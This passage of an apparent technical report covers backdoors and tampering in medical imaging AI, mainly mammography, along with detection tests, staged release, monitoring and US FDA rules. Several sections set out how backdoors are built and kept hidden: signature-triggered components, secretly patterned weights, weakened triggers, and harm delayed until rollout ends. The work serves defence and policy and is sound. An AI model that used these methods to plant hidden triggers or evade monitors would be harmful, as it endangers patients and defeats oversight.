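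The X-ray machine's software matters because it processes the image before the AI receives it. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (2026) found between two and six software versions in use at any one time on 26 Hologic machines in Britain. It points to one of these versions as the cause of a large rise in recalls in an earlier study. A tester who finds that an AI product has started to behave differently should therefore check whether the X-ray machines were also updated.

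### Rare triggers

Accuracy tests are much weaker against a backdoor. If a share *r* of images contain its trigger, the chance that a test of *n* images includes at least one is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*

If a trigger appears in 1 of every 10,000 images, a test of 1,000 images has about a 9.5% chance of including an image with the trigger. Raising the chance to 95% takes about 30,000 images. A backdoor that hides cancers has no visible effect on images of healthy women, so all 30,000 would have to show cancer. Collecting that many would take all 500 hospitals in the example five years. Even then, the tester might see only one or two wrong answers, which would look like ordinary misses.

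If the attacker adds the trigger by hand to chosen patients' images, *r* is zero and so is this chance, however large the test.

### Keeping the test images secret

An attacker who obtains the test images can train the altered model to perform well on them. A sequestered test set guards against this because an independent body keeps the images, runs the product on its own computers, and gives the manufacturer only the results.

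IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, used this arrangement in TrojAI, a program on finding backdoors in AI models. Research teams submitted their detection software, and government testers ran it on models the teams had never seen, according to the program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026). Keeping the test models secret proved useful because many detectors had become too closely fitted to the practice models the teams had received.

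Test images are harder to keep secret with a cloud service, because the hospital has to send them to the vendor's servers. An intruder there could store every image and return the old model's answer whenever the hospital sent the same image again. A hospital that periodically resends a fixed set of scans should therefore keep adding new ones.

### Comparing the new version with the old one

A tester can run both versions on the same images and look at the cases where the answer changed. If tampering were the only change in the mammography example, the new version would miss some cancers the old one caught (losses) and catch none the old one missed (gains). If gains and losses were equally likely, five changes would all be losses only once in 32 times. With about 300 cancers, the tester would have an 80% chance of seeing at least five losses, compared with the 1,170 cancers needed to notice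 the fall in overall sensitivity.

Most of this advantage disappears if the update makes many legitimate changes. Suppose retraining also makes the model detect an additional 3% of the cancers and miss a different 3% that it used to detect. The tester would then need about 1,000 cancers, because the misses caused by the attacker would be mixed with those caused by retraining. Manufacturers could make tampering easier to spot by releasing small updates that each change one thing.

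Besides counting the cancers that the old version caught and the new one missed, radiologists can look at them and may notice that they come from similar women or the same type of machine. Comparing the two versions also works on images without a confirmed diagnosis. A hospital could run both on its most recent mammograms and have a radiologist review the ones whose scores fell the most, without waiting years for follow-up.

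Published comparisons of model versions are rare. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* notes that manufacturers update these products regularly, but mentions only one earlier study that reported results for two successive versions of a mammography AI.

Comparing two versions of a product can't reveal a fault they share, such as a backdoor that was present from the start. Comparing the product with another vendor's might reveal it, provided that the two vendors did not use the same poisoned data or foundation model. But uncompromised products also disagree on many images, which makes such a fault hard to identify.

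Abtahi and colleagues propose a scheme called MEDLEY. For a radiology product, it would run the current version alongside its previous two versions and other vendors' models, and radiologists would review disagreements concentrated in particular groups of patients. The scheme is unvalidated, and Abtahi and colleagues have not assessed its cost or whether it is feasible in a clinic.

*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method that has been used on real scans. A group of independent models checks the answers of an AI product that looks for bleeding in the head, and needs no access to the product's internal workings. On 2,919 imaging studies, the method sorted the product's answers by how much confidence they deserved. The Stanford team built it to catch ordinary unreliable answers, so its performance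 against tampering is unknown.

### Inspecting the weights

Someone who has both the old and new weights can check whether the changes match the manufacturer's description. If the release notes mention only a new threshold, the weights should have the same hash as before. If the manufacturer retrained only the last layer, every other layer should be identical. This check would expose a single-layer edit like the one by Han and colleagues. But full retraining changes nearly every weight, so comparing the two sets is little help in predicting what the model will do.

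Most backdoor detectors work in one of three ways. They examine how the model responds to its training data, inspect its weights, or search for an input that triggers the backdoor.

#### Internal responses to the training data

When a model processes an image, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Poisoned images produce different activations from genuine images with the same label because the model responds to the trigger instead of the disease. Activation clustering divides the images under each label into two groups by their activations and flags the smaller group if it is unusually small. A related method, spectral signatures, finds the direction in which the activations vary most and flags the images furthest along it.

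Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, tested the two methods separately and together. On chest X-rays, the combination scored at least 0.996 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. But these images were only 28 by 28 pixels, whereas a mammogram has millions. On a standard set of small color photographs, both methods failed when 10% of the training images were poisoned. Clustering found none of the poisoned images, and the combination scored 0.545, even though the backdoor worked 97% of the time.

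The likely reason is that too many images were poisoned. The photographs belong to ten equally large categories, so moving another tenth of the images into one category left half of that category poisoned. The method ignores any group that makes up more than 35% of its category, because otherwise it would also flag every clean category. An attacker who knew the rule could deliberately exceed the limit, although an outsider would struggle to poison that much data.

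Backdoors in learned prompts may escape these methods for another reason. When Khan and colleagues added the trigger to medical images, the images' activations shifted but did not form a separate cluster. The researchers think this is because the altered prompt produces part of the backdoor's effect, so the images' activations need not change as much.

#### Patterns in the weights

A second type of detector examines the suspect model's weights without running the model on any images. Its developers collect many clean and backdoored models, measure statistical properties of their weights, and train a program to tell the two kinds apart. In TrojAI, this method was fast and worked best on small models when the teams had plenty of examples to learn from. It was much less effective on large models, where a backdoor's traces are hard to find among billions of weights. A hospital or manufacturer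 would also need a collection of example models similar to the product, and one probably doesn't exist for a commercial mammography AI.

#### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion works backwards from the attacker's goal. For a model *g*, the detector searches for the smallest change *t* for which

*g*(*x* + *t*) = "no cancer" for nearly every image *x*

One test searches for a small change that makes the model give the same answer for every image. It starts with a random change and adjusts it step by step, using the model's weights to calculate which adjustment helps most. A clean model should need a large change. If changing a few pixels is enough, the model probably has a backdoor.

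Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful method in TrojAI, though it takes much more computation than weight analysis. It also raises false alarms, because clean models develop weaknesses that look like backdoors. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and a mammography AI could learn to rely on a marking that one clinic puts on its images. Such weaknesses are still worth finding, since an attacker could exploit them.

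### Detectors and attackers who know about them

TrojAI's results also depended on how strong the backdoor was. In one round with language models, four teams' detectors achieved perfect scores on models whose backdoors worked more than 95% of the time. Testers later tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and the worst result was close to guessing. In an earlier round, on models that answer questions about a text, weaker backdoors made little difference to detection. An attacker who wants to harm many patients does not need a backdoor that works every time, so they could make it less reliable to avoid detection.

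Researchers often don't test how a defence performs against an attacker who has studied it, though this is the test that matters most. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that about 58% considered such an attacker. Over 73% of the defences had been tried on one of two sets of tiny images. When the reviewers ran a selection of the defences, only one still worked on ImageNet-1K, a set of more than a million photographs. The others either left the backdoor working or ruined the model's accuracy. The one that worked cleans the data before training, so it can't help a hospital that receives a finished product.

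Results are similar outside imaging. Boisvert and colleagues tested their backdoored AI agents against one weight-based detector and four models designed to block harmful behaviour. None of the five stopped the attack.

A clean result from a detector is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. An alarm is more useful because it gives the manufacturer a trigger or group of training images to investigate.

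### Backdoors that no practical test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that there are two ways to build a backdoor that a tester cannot find, each under certain assumptions, so better detectors will not solve the whole problem.

The first uses digital signatures against the tester. The attacker takes any finished model *f* and adds a small component that checks every input for a valid signature. An image could carry the signature in tiny brightness differences that nobody can see. If *m* is the main content of the image and *z* is this fine detail, the altered model works as follows:

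*g*(*m*, *z*) = the attacker's answer, if *z* is a valid signature of *m*

*g*(*m*, *z*) = *f*(*m*, *z*) otherwise

A tester without the private key would have to forge a signature to find even one image on which *g* and *f* differ, so comparing the old and new versions on any number of images would show no difference. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but impractical to reverse. Modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

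This backdoor is hidden only from people who test the model by giving it inputs. Someone who could read the weights might notice the extra component, which the researchers did not disguise, but still couldn't produce an image that triggers it. Further training would not necessarily remove the backdoor. The researchers proved that an attacker can rewrite any network so that the usual training method leaves it unchanged. A manufacturer would notice if further training had no effect on the whole model, but the attacker could avoid this by protecting only the signature check.

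The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone with all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of network with one hidden layer and a random first set of weights. The attacker trains the network exactly as agreed but chooses "random" weights that contain a secret pattern. Adding this pattern to an input reverses the model's answer. Distinguishing the chosen weights from truly random ones would require solving a lattice problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. A similar construction for another kind of network with one hidden layer relies on a different hard problem.

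Diagnostic products generally use networks with many layers and train all of them, so the second result does not cover them directly. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends it to deep networks, and even unlimited computing power would hardly help a tester find the backdoor. But the method works only if the network's first layer is a fixed table of random numbers that compresses the input. The backdoor also has a different effect, letting the attacker find two very different inputs that the model treats as almost the same.

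#### What the proofs leave open

The 2022 theorem shows only that some backdoors are undetectable. An undetectable backdoor must leave the model's output unchanged on practically every ordinary image, because otherwise an accuracy test would eventually expose it. The update in the mammography example harms women whose images nobody has altered, so it can't be undetectable in this sense. An attacker who wants an undetectable backdoor must also add a signature or secret pattern to each victim's images.

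The attacker also needs control over the model or its training. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studied attackers who can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples. He proved they cannot keep the rule behind the trigger secret from a defender who has the weights and as many labeled examples as the attackers used. The defender can repeat the attackers' training on those examples, and the resulting model will recognize triggers too. This could help a manufacturer block further attacks once it had collected examples of triggered images, but it does not help anyone notice the backdoor initially.

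A manufacturer that hires another company only to run the training could demand a mathematical proof that the company followed the agreed procedure. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, unless the manufacturer supplied them. Producing the proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself. Such a proof also doesn't solve the problem when the supplier designs the model as well as training it, as the developer of a foundation model does.

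### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this approach to washing hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none. Their method runs the model on other inputs and works out the answer from its outputs.

Suppose the true risk score *f* is a weighted sum of a patient's measurements *x*. Instead of asking the model about *x*, the defender picks random measurements *u* and asks about *x* + *u* and *u* separately. For a weighted sum,

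*f*(*x* + *u*) − *f*(*u*) = *f*(*x*)

The attacker may have corrupted the model's answer for this patient but can't predict which other inputs the defender will choose. If the model is right about most inputs, repeating this with different values of *u* and taking the median result will nearly always give a good answer. The full method also ensures that the inputs resemble data from ordinary patients, because a model may be unreliable on other inputs.

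A hospital could use this method without the model's weights, because it only needs to send inputs and read the results. However, the method works only if the true answers follow one of a few simple mathematical forms, such as a weighted sum or a polynomial. Some risk calculators might come close enough. Nobody knows such a formula for recognizing cancer in a mammogram, and subtracting one woman's result from another's would be meaningless. The researchers call their evidence preliminary.

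Smoothing is easier to apply to images. The defender makes several copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and averages the model's answers, which can mask a trigger that is fainter than the noise. The attacker can counter this by making the trigger stronger or by corrupting the answers for all similar images. Too much noise would also hide real tumours.

Other simple image changes also give uneven protection. Khan and colleagues tried blurring, compression and two similar treatments on backdoored medical models. On COVID-19 X-rays, the treatments lowered the attack's success rate against MedCLIP from 99.6% to between 52% and 64%. On slides of digestive tissue, one treatment raised the attack's success rate against QuiltNet from 82% to 99% and cut the model's accuracy on ordinary slides from 90% to 49%. The researchers did not test attackers who prepare for these treatments,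 leaving that to future work.

### Who can run each test

Vendors of commercial products usually keep their model weights secret, and the weights file may be encrypted even when it is stored on a hospital's own server. The hospital can then test the updated model only by giving it images and studying the outputs.

| Test | What the tester needs | Who can run it if the vendor withholds the weights | Status |
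| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, overall and by group | Labeled images with details of the patient and machine | A screening programme, an independent laboratory or many hospitals together | Common for measuring accuracy |
| Old version against new | Both versions, or saved results from the old one | A hospital with on-site software; a cloud customer that saved earlier results | Few published comparisons |
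| Another vendor's model | A second product | Any hospital that can pay for one | Unvalidated for detecting tampering |
| Changes in image processing, such as blurring | Control over the images sent to the product | Any hospital, if the vendor permits it | Laboratory only; can reduce accuracy |
| Weight analysis | Readable weights and similar example models | Only the vendor | Research models only |
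| Trigger inversion | Readable weights and some clean images | Only the vendor | Research models only |
| Activation clustering and spectral signatures | Readable weights and the training data | Only the vendor, and only for training data it has | Research models only |

A vendor that suspects its own employees or build system is a poor choice to run the last three tests alone. It could give an independent laboratory confidential access to the weights, and a hospital could require this before buying the product. Reese and colleagues recommend that a dedicated team or certification body test AI models before organizations use them in critical systems. For mammography, the same laboratory could keep the sequestered images, since few hospitals will have enough cancer cases of their own.

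## Staged release, monitoring and tracing affected patients

An update that passes its acceptance test may still be harmful. The number of patients it harms depends on how fast it spreads and how soon somebody notices the problem. Staged release slows the spread by giving the update to a few sites first and to the rest only if nothing goes wrong.

### Releasing an update in stages

The table shows a possible release plan for the mammography AI in the earlier example. The last column counts the cancers that both the AI and the clinicians would miss because of the tampered update. At all 500 hospitals, this comes to 68 a year.

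| Stage | Hospitals | Length | Extra cancers missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silent running | 500 | 2 months | 0 |
| Pilot | 10 | 3 months | 0.3 |
| Wider release | 100 | 3 months | 3.4 |
| Full release | 500 | Until somebody finds the fault | 68 a year |

During silent running, the new version reads every scan alongside the old one, but clinicians see only the old version's results. The new version's mistakes can't harm anyone, so it can run at every hospital from the start, which shortens the test. A tester needs about 300 cancers to have a good chance of noticing the tampering, even if the update changes nothing else. All 500 hospitals together see that many in 18 days, while ten hospitals would need two and a half years.

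Running the new version silently also exposes its errors sooner. If it misses a cancer that the old version flags, the radiologist will probably recall the woman, and a biopsy can confirm the cancer within weeks. After release, the same cancer might go undetected until her next screening. The main drawback is the extra computing, since two models have to process every scan.

A pilot shows how radiologists respond to the new version, which silent running can't. It also limits the harm and catches obvious faults, such as missing results. The pilot hospitals should differ in their X-ray machines and patients, so that a fault limited to one type of machine can appear. But ten hospitals would see only about 30 cancers in three months, and the tampered version would miss, on average, less than one more of these than the old version. A pilot that finds no problems is therefore almost no evidence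 against this kind of attack.

An attacker can also plan for a staged release by delaying the harm until the release is complete. The attacker can write code that waits before acting, as the SolarWinds backdoor did, or refrain from using a backdoor's trigger until then.

### A rule for stopping automatically

The manufacturer should decide in advance what result will halt the release. Otherwise, staff who want to complete the rollout may find an innocent explanation for each bad result. The stopping rule also has to allow for repeated checks. A weekly test with a 5% chance of a false alarm would stop nearly half of all sound updates within 12 weeks, if the weekly results were independent.

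One way to decide when to stop a staged release is to keep a running score that starts at 1. Whenever doctors confirm a cancer that the old version flagged and the new one missed, the computer multiplies the score by 1.6. If the new version flagged the cancer and the old one missed it, the computer multiplies the score by 0.4. The release stops if the score reaches 20.

If the new version is as good as the old one, losses and gains are equally likely and the average factor is (1.6 + 0.4)/2 = 1. A score that stays level on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often anyone checks it. Seven losses without a gain raise the score to 1.6⁷ ≈ 27 and stop the release. If tampering were the only change, seven losses would take about 19 days of running the new version silently at all 500 hospitals, plus the time to confirm the cancers.

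If retraining also makes the model catch 3% more of the cancers and miss a different 3%, factors of 1.6 and 0.4 would be too extreme, because each gain would cancel about two losses. Milder factors such as 1.3 and 0.7 would stop the tampered update after about two months on average.

### Returning to the last trusted version

If the hospital keeps the old version installed, it can switch back within minutes. But the version before the bad one may not be safe either, because an intruder may have been inside the manufacturer's build system for months. The last trusted version is the newest one that predates the break-in. An old version may also contain security flaws that later ones fixed. Manufacturers can avoid bringing those flaws back by packaging the weights separately from the program, so that a hospital can restore old weights and keep the repaired code.

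If no version is trustworthy, radiologists have to work without the AI. This is harder for hospitals that have reduced human reading. A screening programme that adopts the Swedish method needs a plan for finding extra readers at short notice.

### What monitoring can measure

Once the new version is in use, some signs of trouble appear within days and others take years.

| Measurement | Available after | Main weakness |
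| --- | --- | --- |
| Results on a fixed set of old scans | Minutes | Covers only the faults those scans happen to expose |
| Share of scans flagged | Days to weeks | Changes for many innocent reasons |
| Disagreement between AI and clinicians | Days to weeks | Shrinks if clinicians follow the AI's mistakes |
| Cancers that clinicians found and the AI missed | Weeks to months | Omits cancers that both missed |
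| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | One to three years | Too late for many patients |

Suppose the AI flags 10% of mammograms and the tampering halves the flags in the targeted group, which makes up 5% of women. The average hospital would lose about five of its 200 flags a year, but chance alone typically moves that total by 13. Across all 500 hospitals, the share flagged would fall from 10% to 9.75%. Over two months, chance would be unlikely to produce that drop, but retraining or a new type of X-ray machine could cause a change of the same size.

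Cancers that the AI misses but clinicians find are a better sign of tampering. If clinicians catch half of the cancers the AI misses, they would normally find about one a month in the targeted group across all 500 hospitals, compared with about seven if the AI had been tampered with. But somebody has to collect the results from every hospital and examine that group specifically.

To keep automation bias from hiding disagreements, a hospital can have radiologists read a random sample of scans before they see the AI's result.

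Abtahi and colleagues argue that US and European privacy law may restrict the comparisons between patients and institutions that would expose poisoning. Hospitals could share monthly totals for each group instead of patient records, though a count of one or two at a small hospital might still identify someone.

Surveys suggest that many US hospitals check their AI, but don't show how well they do it. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) found that 65% of hospitals used AI or predictive models in 2023. Of those, 61% had evaluated accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had checked for bias. A US government survey covering 2024 found more checking, with about four in five hospitals that used these models reporting some evaluation after a model went into use. Hospitals reported these answers themselves, and the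 answers mainly concern predictions in electronic health records. A hospital that had checked one model once could answer yes, but would be unlikely to notice an error affecting 5% of its patients.

### The 491-day figure

Staged release takes months, which is a serious drawback when an update fixes a security flaw. Hospitals are already slow to install such fixes. US officials and companies often say hospitals take 491 days on average.

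Hodson (2026) reports that Siemens Healthineers gave 491 days as the average time to apply critical security updates to hospital equipment, citing Brundage's essay for the think tank IFP, *Operation Patchlight*. The essay links its hospital statistics to slides from an event that the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US government agency, held for potential applicants in June 2024. ARPA-H uses the 491-day figure to justify a research programme, and Siemens is now one of the companies it funds.

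ARPA-H official Jennifer Roberts attributed the figure to "industry data" at a 2025 conference, according to CyberScoop's *DARPA believes AI Cyber Challenge could upend patching* (2025). The article does not name the study, and none of these accounts explains which hospitals or devices the average covers.

The meaning of the 491-day average has also shifted. Roberts described the time between a patch becoming available and hospitals deploying it, while Brundage narrowed this to critical updates for equipment. CyberScoop reported that Jim O'Neill, deputy secretary of the US health department, said patching in health care "can take" an average of 491 days, compared with 60 to 90 in most other industries. A few old machines that went years without an update could also raise the average considerably.

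ARPA-H's programme description, *UPGRADE*, states that health care technology can take over a year to patch at scale. That is probably right, though the exact figure is not very reliable. It is also of little use for estimating patch times for cloud AI, which a vendor can patch for every customer in a day.

### Why hospitals install fixes slowly

Writing a fix is often quicker than getting it to hospitals. In a US government contest, AI systems submitted patches for software flaws in an average of 45 minutes, according to DARPA, the defence research agency that ran it. But RSA Conference points out that most hospitals can't rebuild the products they bought, so they have to wait for the manufacturer. It gives the example of DCMTK, a free toolkit for medical image files, whose developers made a fix public without issuing a numbered release. As with MONAI Label, attackers could study the fix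 before most users had it.

Hospitals then have trouble installing the updates they receive. Andrew Carney, who manages the ARPA-H programme, told Healthcare Dive that a large company may run fewer than ten operating systems, while a single hospital system has products from a great many vendors and can rarely take anything offline. *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management* (2022) examined 132 delayed patching tasks at two health care organizations and attributed the delays to human and organizational factors as well as technical ones. Hodson adds that clinical staff postpone updates for fear of disruption.

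There is some reason to be cautious about patching quickly. *Operational disruption in healthcare associated with software functionality issue* describes a security patch that disrupted care. Many older devices also can't verify that a patch is genuine, according to *Securing the Internet of Medical Things (IoMT)* (2025), so patching them faster would also make it easier to deliver a malicious update.

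The backlog seems to be growing. Paubox (2026), which sells security products to health care organizations, cites an analysis that found these organizations had fixed only 6% of the risks identified in the first half of 2026, down from 23% a year earlier. The analysis also found that the number of serious vulnerabilities they encountered had risen by 60%.

### ARPA-H's UPGRADE programme

ARPA-H launched UPGRADE in 2024 to help hospitals find and fix vulnerabilities with much less manual work. The program aims to secure equipment "in days instead of months", according to ARPA-H's *UPGRADE launches to fortify medical devices against cyber threats*. The agency announced that it would invest over $50 million and later chose ten teams, with an initial commitment of up to $43 million.

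The programme has four parts. Some teams develop tools that detect vulnerabilities, and others create defences against them. A third group builds digital twins, which are simulated copies of hospital equipment, so that staff can test a patch before installing it. The fourth part is a platform that combines these tools and manages the repairs.

Georgia Tech's project, worth up to $12 million, simulates a whole hospital network. TechTarget's *Georgia Tech builds network sandbox to test hospital cyber defenses* reports that three Georgia health systems are taking part and that the project was in the first of about three years. Northeastern University has up to $19 million to build simulations covering thousands of devices. Siemens has $6.9 million for the first phase of a project that uses simulated patient visits to decide which systems to patch first and when. Vanderbilt University's project,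 described in *Vanderbilt researchers receive funding for ARPA-H UPGRADE project to protect medical devices* (2026), can receive up to $7 million.

These simulations could shorten the wait by showing that a patch won't stop an MRI machine from working. They are not designed to show whether a diagnostic model still finds cancers, so a hospital that used them to speed up every update would still need to test new model weights separately.

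### Fast fixes and slow model changes

Manufacturers can help hospitals install security fixes quickly and still test model changes carefully by releasing the two separately. If a fix doesn't change the weights, threshold or image preprocessing, their hashes should stay the same, and the product should give every test scan the same score as before, apart from tiny rounding differences. A hospital could check this in an hour and install the fix within days, while a retrained model goes through months of silent running and pilots.

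Even an urgent fix should go to a few computers first, since the faulty CrowdStrike file crashed machines almost at once. But a short trial wouldn't catch code that does harm only later, and an attacker would prefer the faster release process. The manufacturer therefore needs to protect its fast releases at least as well as its slow ones.

A hospital that isn't ready to install a fix can restrict what the vulnerable product connects to. The title of an interview by Zorz (2026), *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it*, sums up this approach. For example, a mammography AI needs to connect to the image archive and perhaps to its manufacturer, but not to the rest of the internet. Restricting its connections gives the hospital more time to install the fix, but doesn't remove the flaw.

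### Recovering from a compromise

If the manufacturer discovers after a year that an intruder altered the mammography AI, hospitals should stop using the altered version at once. Disconnecting the computer from the network preserves more evidence than wiping it. Reinstalling the product could also destroy evidence, so hospitals should first copy the weights, program, settings and logs, and record a hash of each file to show that nobody has changed the copies since.

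The manufacturer then revokes the signing keys and passwords the intruder could have reached. It has to replace them all at the same time to avoid leaving a gap like the one in the Trivy case. Offline products won't receive the revocation until they reconnect or somebody updates them on site.

Next, the investigators determine when each hospital used the altered version and list every scan it read. In the example, that is 1,000,000 mammograms, which radiologists would need almost 17,000 hours to reread at one minute each. The investigators can shorten the list by running the last trusted version on the same images and selecting those that it flags but the altered version did not.

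If tampering were the only difference between the two versions, this would leave about 2,500 mammograms to reread, which would take about 42 hours. About 135 of those women would have cancer. Doctors would already have found about half of the cancers, so rereading could find up to 68 more. Hospitals have an advantage here over the doctors who reviewed the QRISK2 scores, because an archived scan doesn't change as the patient gets older.

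The list would be longer if the versions also differed for legitimate reasons, and it would omit cancers that the trusted version misses. If early results show that most of the errors affect one group, radiologists should reread all of that group's scans, or at least run another vendor's product on them.

The hospital should first contact women whose result has changed, ideally by telephone and with an appointment ready to offer. Speed matters less for some other conditions. A patient whose brain bleed the AI missed a year ago has probably recovered, suffered lasting damage or died, but the patient or family still deserves an explanation.

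It is harder to decide what to tell the other women, most of whom received the right result. Individual letters would worry many of them, but they may hear about the attack in the news anyway. A public announcement with a way for each woman to check whether she was affected seems a reasonable compromise, in addition to any reports the law requires.

### Records that make this possible

Investigators can trace patients only if the hospital has kept the right information for every scan:

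- **The scan's identifier, date and machine,** which let staff find the image and look for patterns.
- **The version number and a hash of the manifest,** since the version number alone may not reveal tampering.
- **The score and whether the product flagged the scan.**
- **Whether the clinician saw the AI's result before deciding.** If not, the AI can't have influenced the diagnosis.
- **For a language model, the prompt, any reference material it retrieved and the dated version of the outside model.**

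For an imaging product, a record like this takes up about a kilobyte, so a million of them would fit on a cheap memory stick. Getting every product to supply the information is harder. Many hospitals don't even have a complete list of their equipment. *Hospital Cybersecurity Trends 2026* (Pennic, 2025) reports a survey by the security company Asimily in which 43% of security chiefs named full visibility of their devices as their most urgent unsolved problem. Hospitals should also store the records where an intruder in the AI product can't alter them, and keep them for several years, because some missed cancers take that long to appear.

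If a vendor changes a cloud model without notice, even a hospital that keeps careful records may know when it sent a scan but not which version of the model read it. If the vendor has deleted the old version, nobody can run it again to identify the scans it would have misread. A vendor that rents its model from another company may never have had a copy. The hospital would then have to treat every scan since the earliest possible date of the attack as suspect.

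A hospital that runs the same test scans through its model every week can sometimes narrow down when the model or its settings changed. If the scores change between March 3 and March 10, the change probably happened that week.

### What hospitals can require in contracts

Recent advice for hospitals supports some of these demands. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published voluntary guidance that includes continued monitoring of AI tools and confidential reporting of safety events. Censinet, which sells risk management software, advises hospitals to verify update paths, signatures and deadlines for fixing serious flaws.

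Allani (2026), in *Medical Device Defence*, says that manufacturers most often don't respond when hospitals contact them about known vulnerabilities. He wants regulators to make patch deadlines a condition of selling a device and to require manufacturers to publish the date when security support ends. Hospitals can write both terms into their own contracts without waiting for regulators.

For medical AI, a contract could also require the vendor to:

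- announce every change to the weights, threshold, preprocessing, prompts or outside model, and let the hospital delay it without losing security fixes;
- permit silent running and independent tests;
- attach a version number and manifest hash to each result;
- keep every released version for several years and rerun old scans on request;
- report a suspected compromise within a fixed time, such as 72 hours, even if nobody has stolen patient data;
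- preserve its logs, help identify affected patients and pay for the rereading.

A vendor that relies on another company's model can promise only what that company allows, so the hospital should ask to see that company's terms before it buys. Small hospitals have little bargaining power, but they could buy jointly or adopt terms that a larger health system has already negotiated.

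## What United States law requires of updates

Hospitals have to negotiate many of these terms because federal law doesn't impose them. The binding rules on device updates are in the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act and the FDA's regulations under it. The FDA also publishes guidance, in which "should" indicates a recommendation, not a requirement. Manufacturers can take another approach if it satisfies the law. Guidance still influences them because it shows what FDA reviewers expect in an application.

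### Section 524B

Congress added section 524B to the Act in December 2022. It applies to cyber devices, which the U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* defines as devices that include software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to cyber threats. The FDA interprets this broadly, counting a device with a USB port as able to connect to the internet even if the manufacturer never intended it to. Hogan Lovells' *FDA finalizes cyber device “select updates” guidance* concludes that the agency will probably treat any device that can receive an update as a cyber device. That would include practically every medical AI product that counts as a device.

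A manufacturer that applies to sell a cyber device must:

- submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the device is on sale, including how it will handle reports from outside researchers;
- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device "and related systems" are secure;
- release patches on a regular schedule for known unacceptable vulnerabilities, and as soon as possible for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks;
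- give the FDA an SBOM that includes commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components.

Breaking the rules on secure processes and patches is a prohibited act, so the FDA can take the manufacturer to court. But the law sets no deadline in days. Each manufacturer proposes and justifies its own patching schedule, and the FDA suggests that a surgical robot may need a shorter cycle than a connected thermometer. The law also doesn't require hospitals to install the patches.

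The law covers "related systems" as well as the device itself. The FDA counts the manufacturer's update servers among them, so a manufacturer that left its servers as exposed as M.E.Doc's could be breaking the law even if the device were secure. Build servers like the one the SolarWinds intruders used would probably count too, because although the FDA doesn't name them, it includes other equipment that the manufacturer controls.

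The SBOM requirement covers less of the supply chain. Neither the law nor the guidance mentions listing the training data, the tools used to label it or the pretrained model. An SBOM could therefore meet the requirement without revealing that a product's labels came from a compromised MONAI Label server.

### Devices authorized before 2023

Section 524B applies to submissions made since March 29, 2023. The manufacturer of a device authorized in 2021 can keep selling it without an SBOM or a patching plan until it changes the device enough to need a new submission. Several hundred of the AI devices on the FDA's list predate the law, although many have probably had a newer version authorized since.

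This arrangement could discourage some useful updates. A small company with an old product might put off an improvement because the new submission would also require a vulnerability plan, security documents and an SBOM.

The FDA can act against a dangerously insecure device even if it was authorized before December 29, 2022, because Congress specified that section 524B doesn't limit the agency's general authority over the safety of devices, including the cybersecurity of those authorized before that date. But the FDA can't rely on a missing SBOM as the violation for such a device.

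### The FDA's recommendations for updates

The FDA's cybersecurity guidance of February 2026 contains the most detailed US advice on protecting updates. It recommends that a device:

- refuse any update whose cryptographic authentication is absent or fails;
- check the version number as well as the software, using a signature or similar code that covers both;
- block a return to an older version unless safety makes it absolutely necessary, and log any exception;
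- confirm that software and configuration are authentic before using them;
- use cryptography that experts expect to stay strong for the device's whole service life.

A head-scan product that followed this advice would block both the forced rollback and the edited threshold described earlier. The last recommendation is the hardest to meet, especially for long-lived equipment that can check only RSA signatures.

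The FDA also wants manufacturers to describe the whole path of an update, including the parts they don't control. Its example is software sent from an update server to a clinic's programmer for heart implants, the type of machine Medtronic took offline in 2018. The FDA says manufacturers should assume that an attacker controls the hospital's network and can alter, block or replay messages.

A separate document, the multi-patient harm view, should explain how the manufacturer would prevent or respond to an attack on many devices at once. The FDA's example is a set of bedside monitors that all restart together, leaving too few staff to watch every patient. Hospitals would notice that immediately. The document should also cover harm that is harder to notice, such as an AI product missing cancers at 500 hospitals, but the manufacturer has to identify such cases itself.

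The FDA considers it impossible to calculate the likelihood of an attack from past incidents, so it asks manufacturers to judge how easily someone could exploit each weakness. A manufacturer that follows this advice can't dismiss tampering just because nobody has documented a case.

Manufacturers should also record how long each patch takes to reach every device in use, to the extent they know, and include the averages in later submissions. If the FDA published those figures by type of device, hospitals would no longer have to rely on the poorly documented 491-day average.

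### Do new weights count as "a change to an algorithm"?

When a changed device needs a new submission, the FDA wants the full set of cybersecurity documents if the change may affect cybersecurity, such as a new connection or update mechanism. It accepts much less documentation for changes that are unlikely to affect it. Its examples are new materials, a new sterilization method and "a change to an algorithm without change to architecture/software structure/connectivity".

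The guidance doesn't define "algorithm" or mention weights. But retrained weights appear to fit the description. The new head-scan model has the same layers as the old one, runs in the same program and connects to the same image archive. Only the numbers have changed, so a manufacturer could reasonably choose the shorter paperwork, which consists of:

- a reference to its earlier vulnerability plan, with a summary of any changes;
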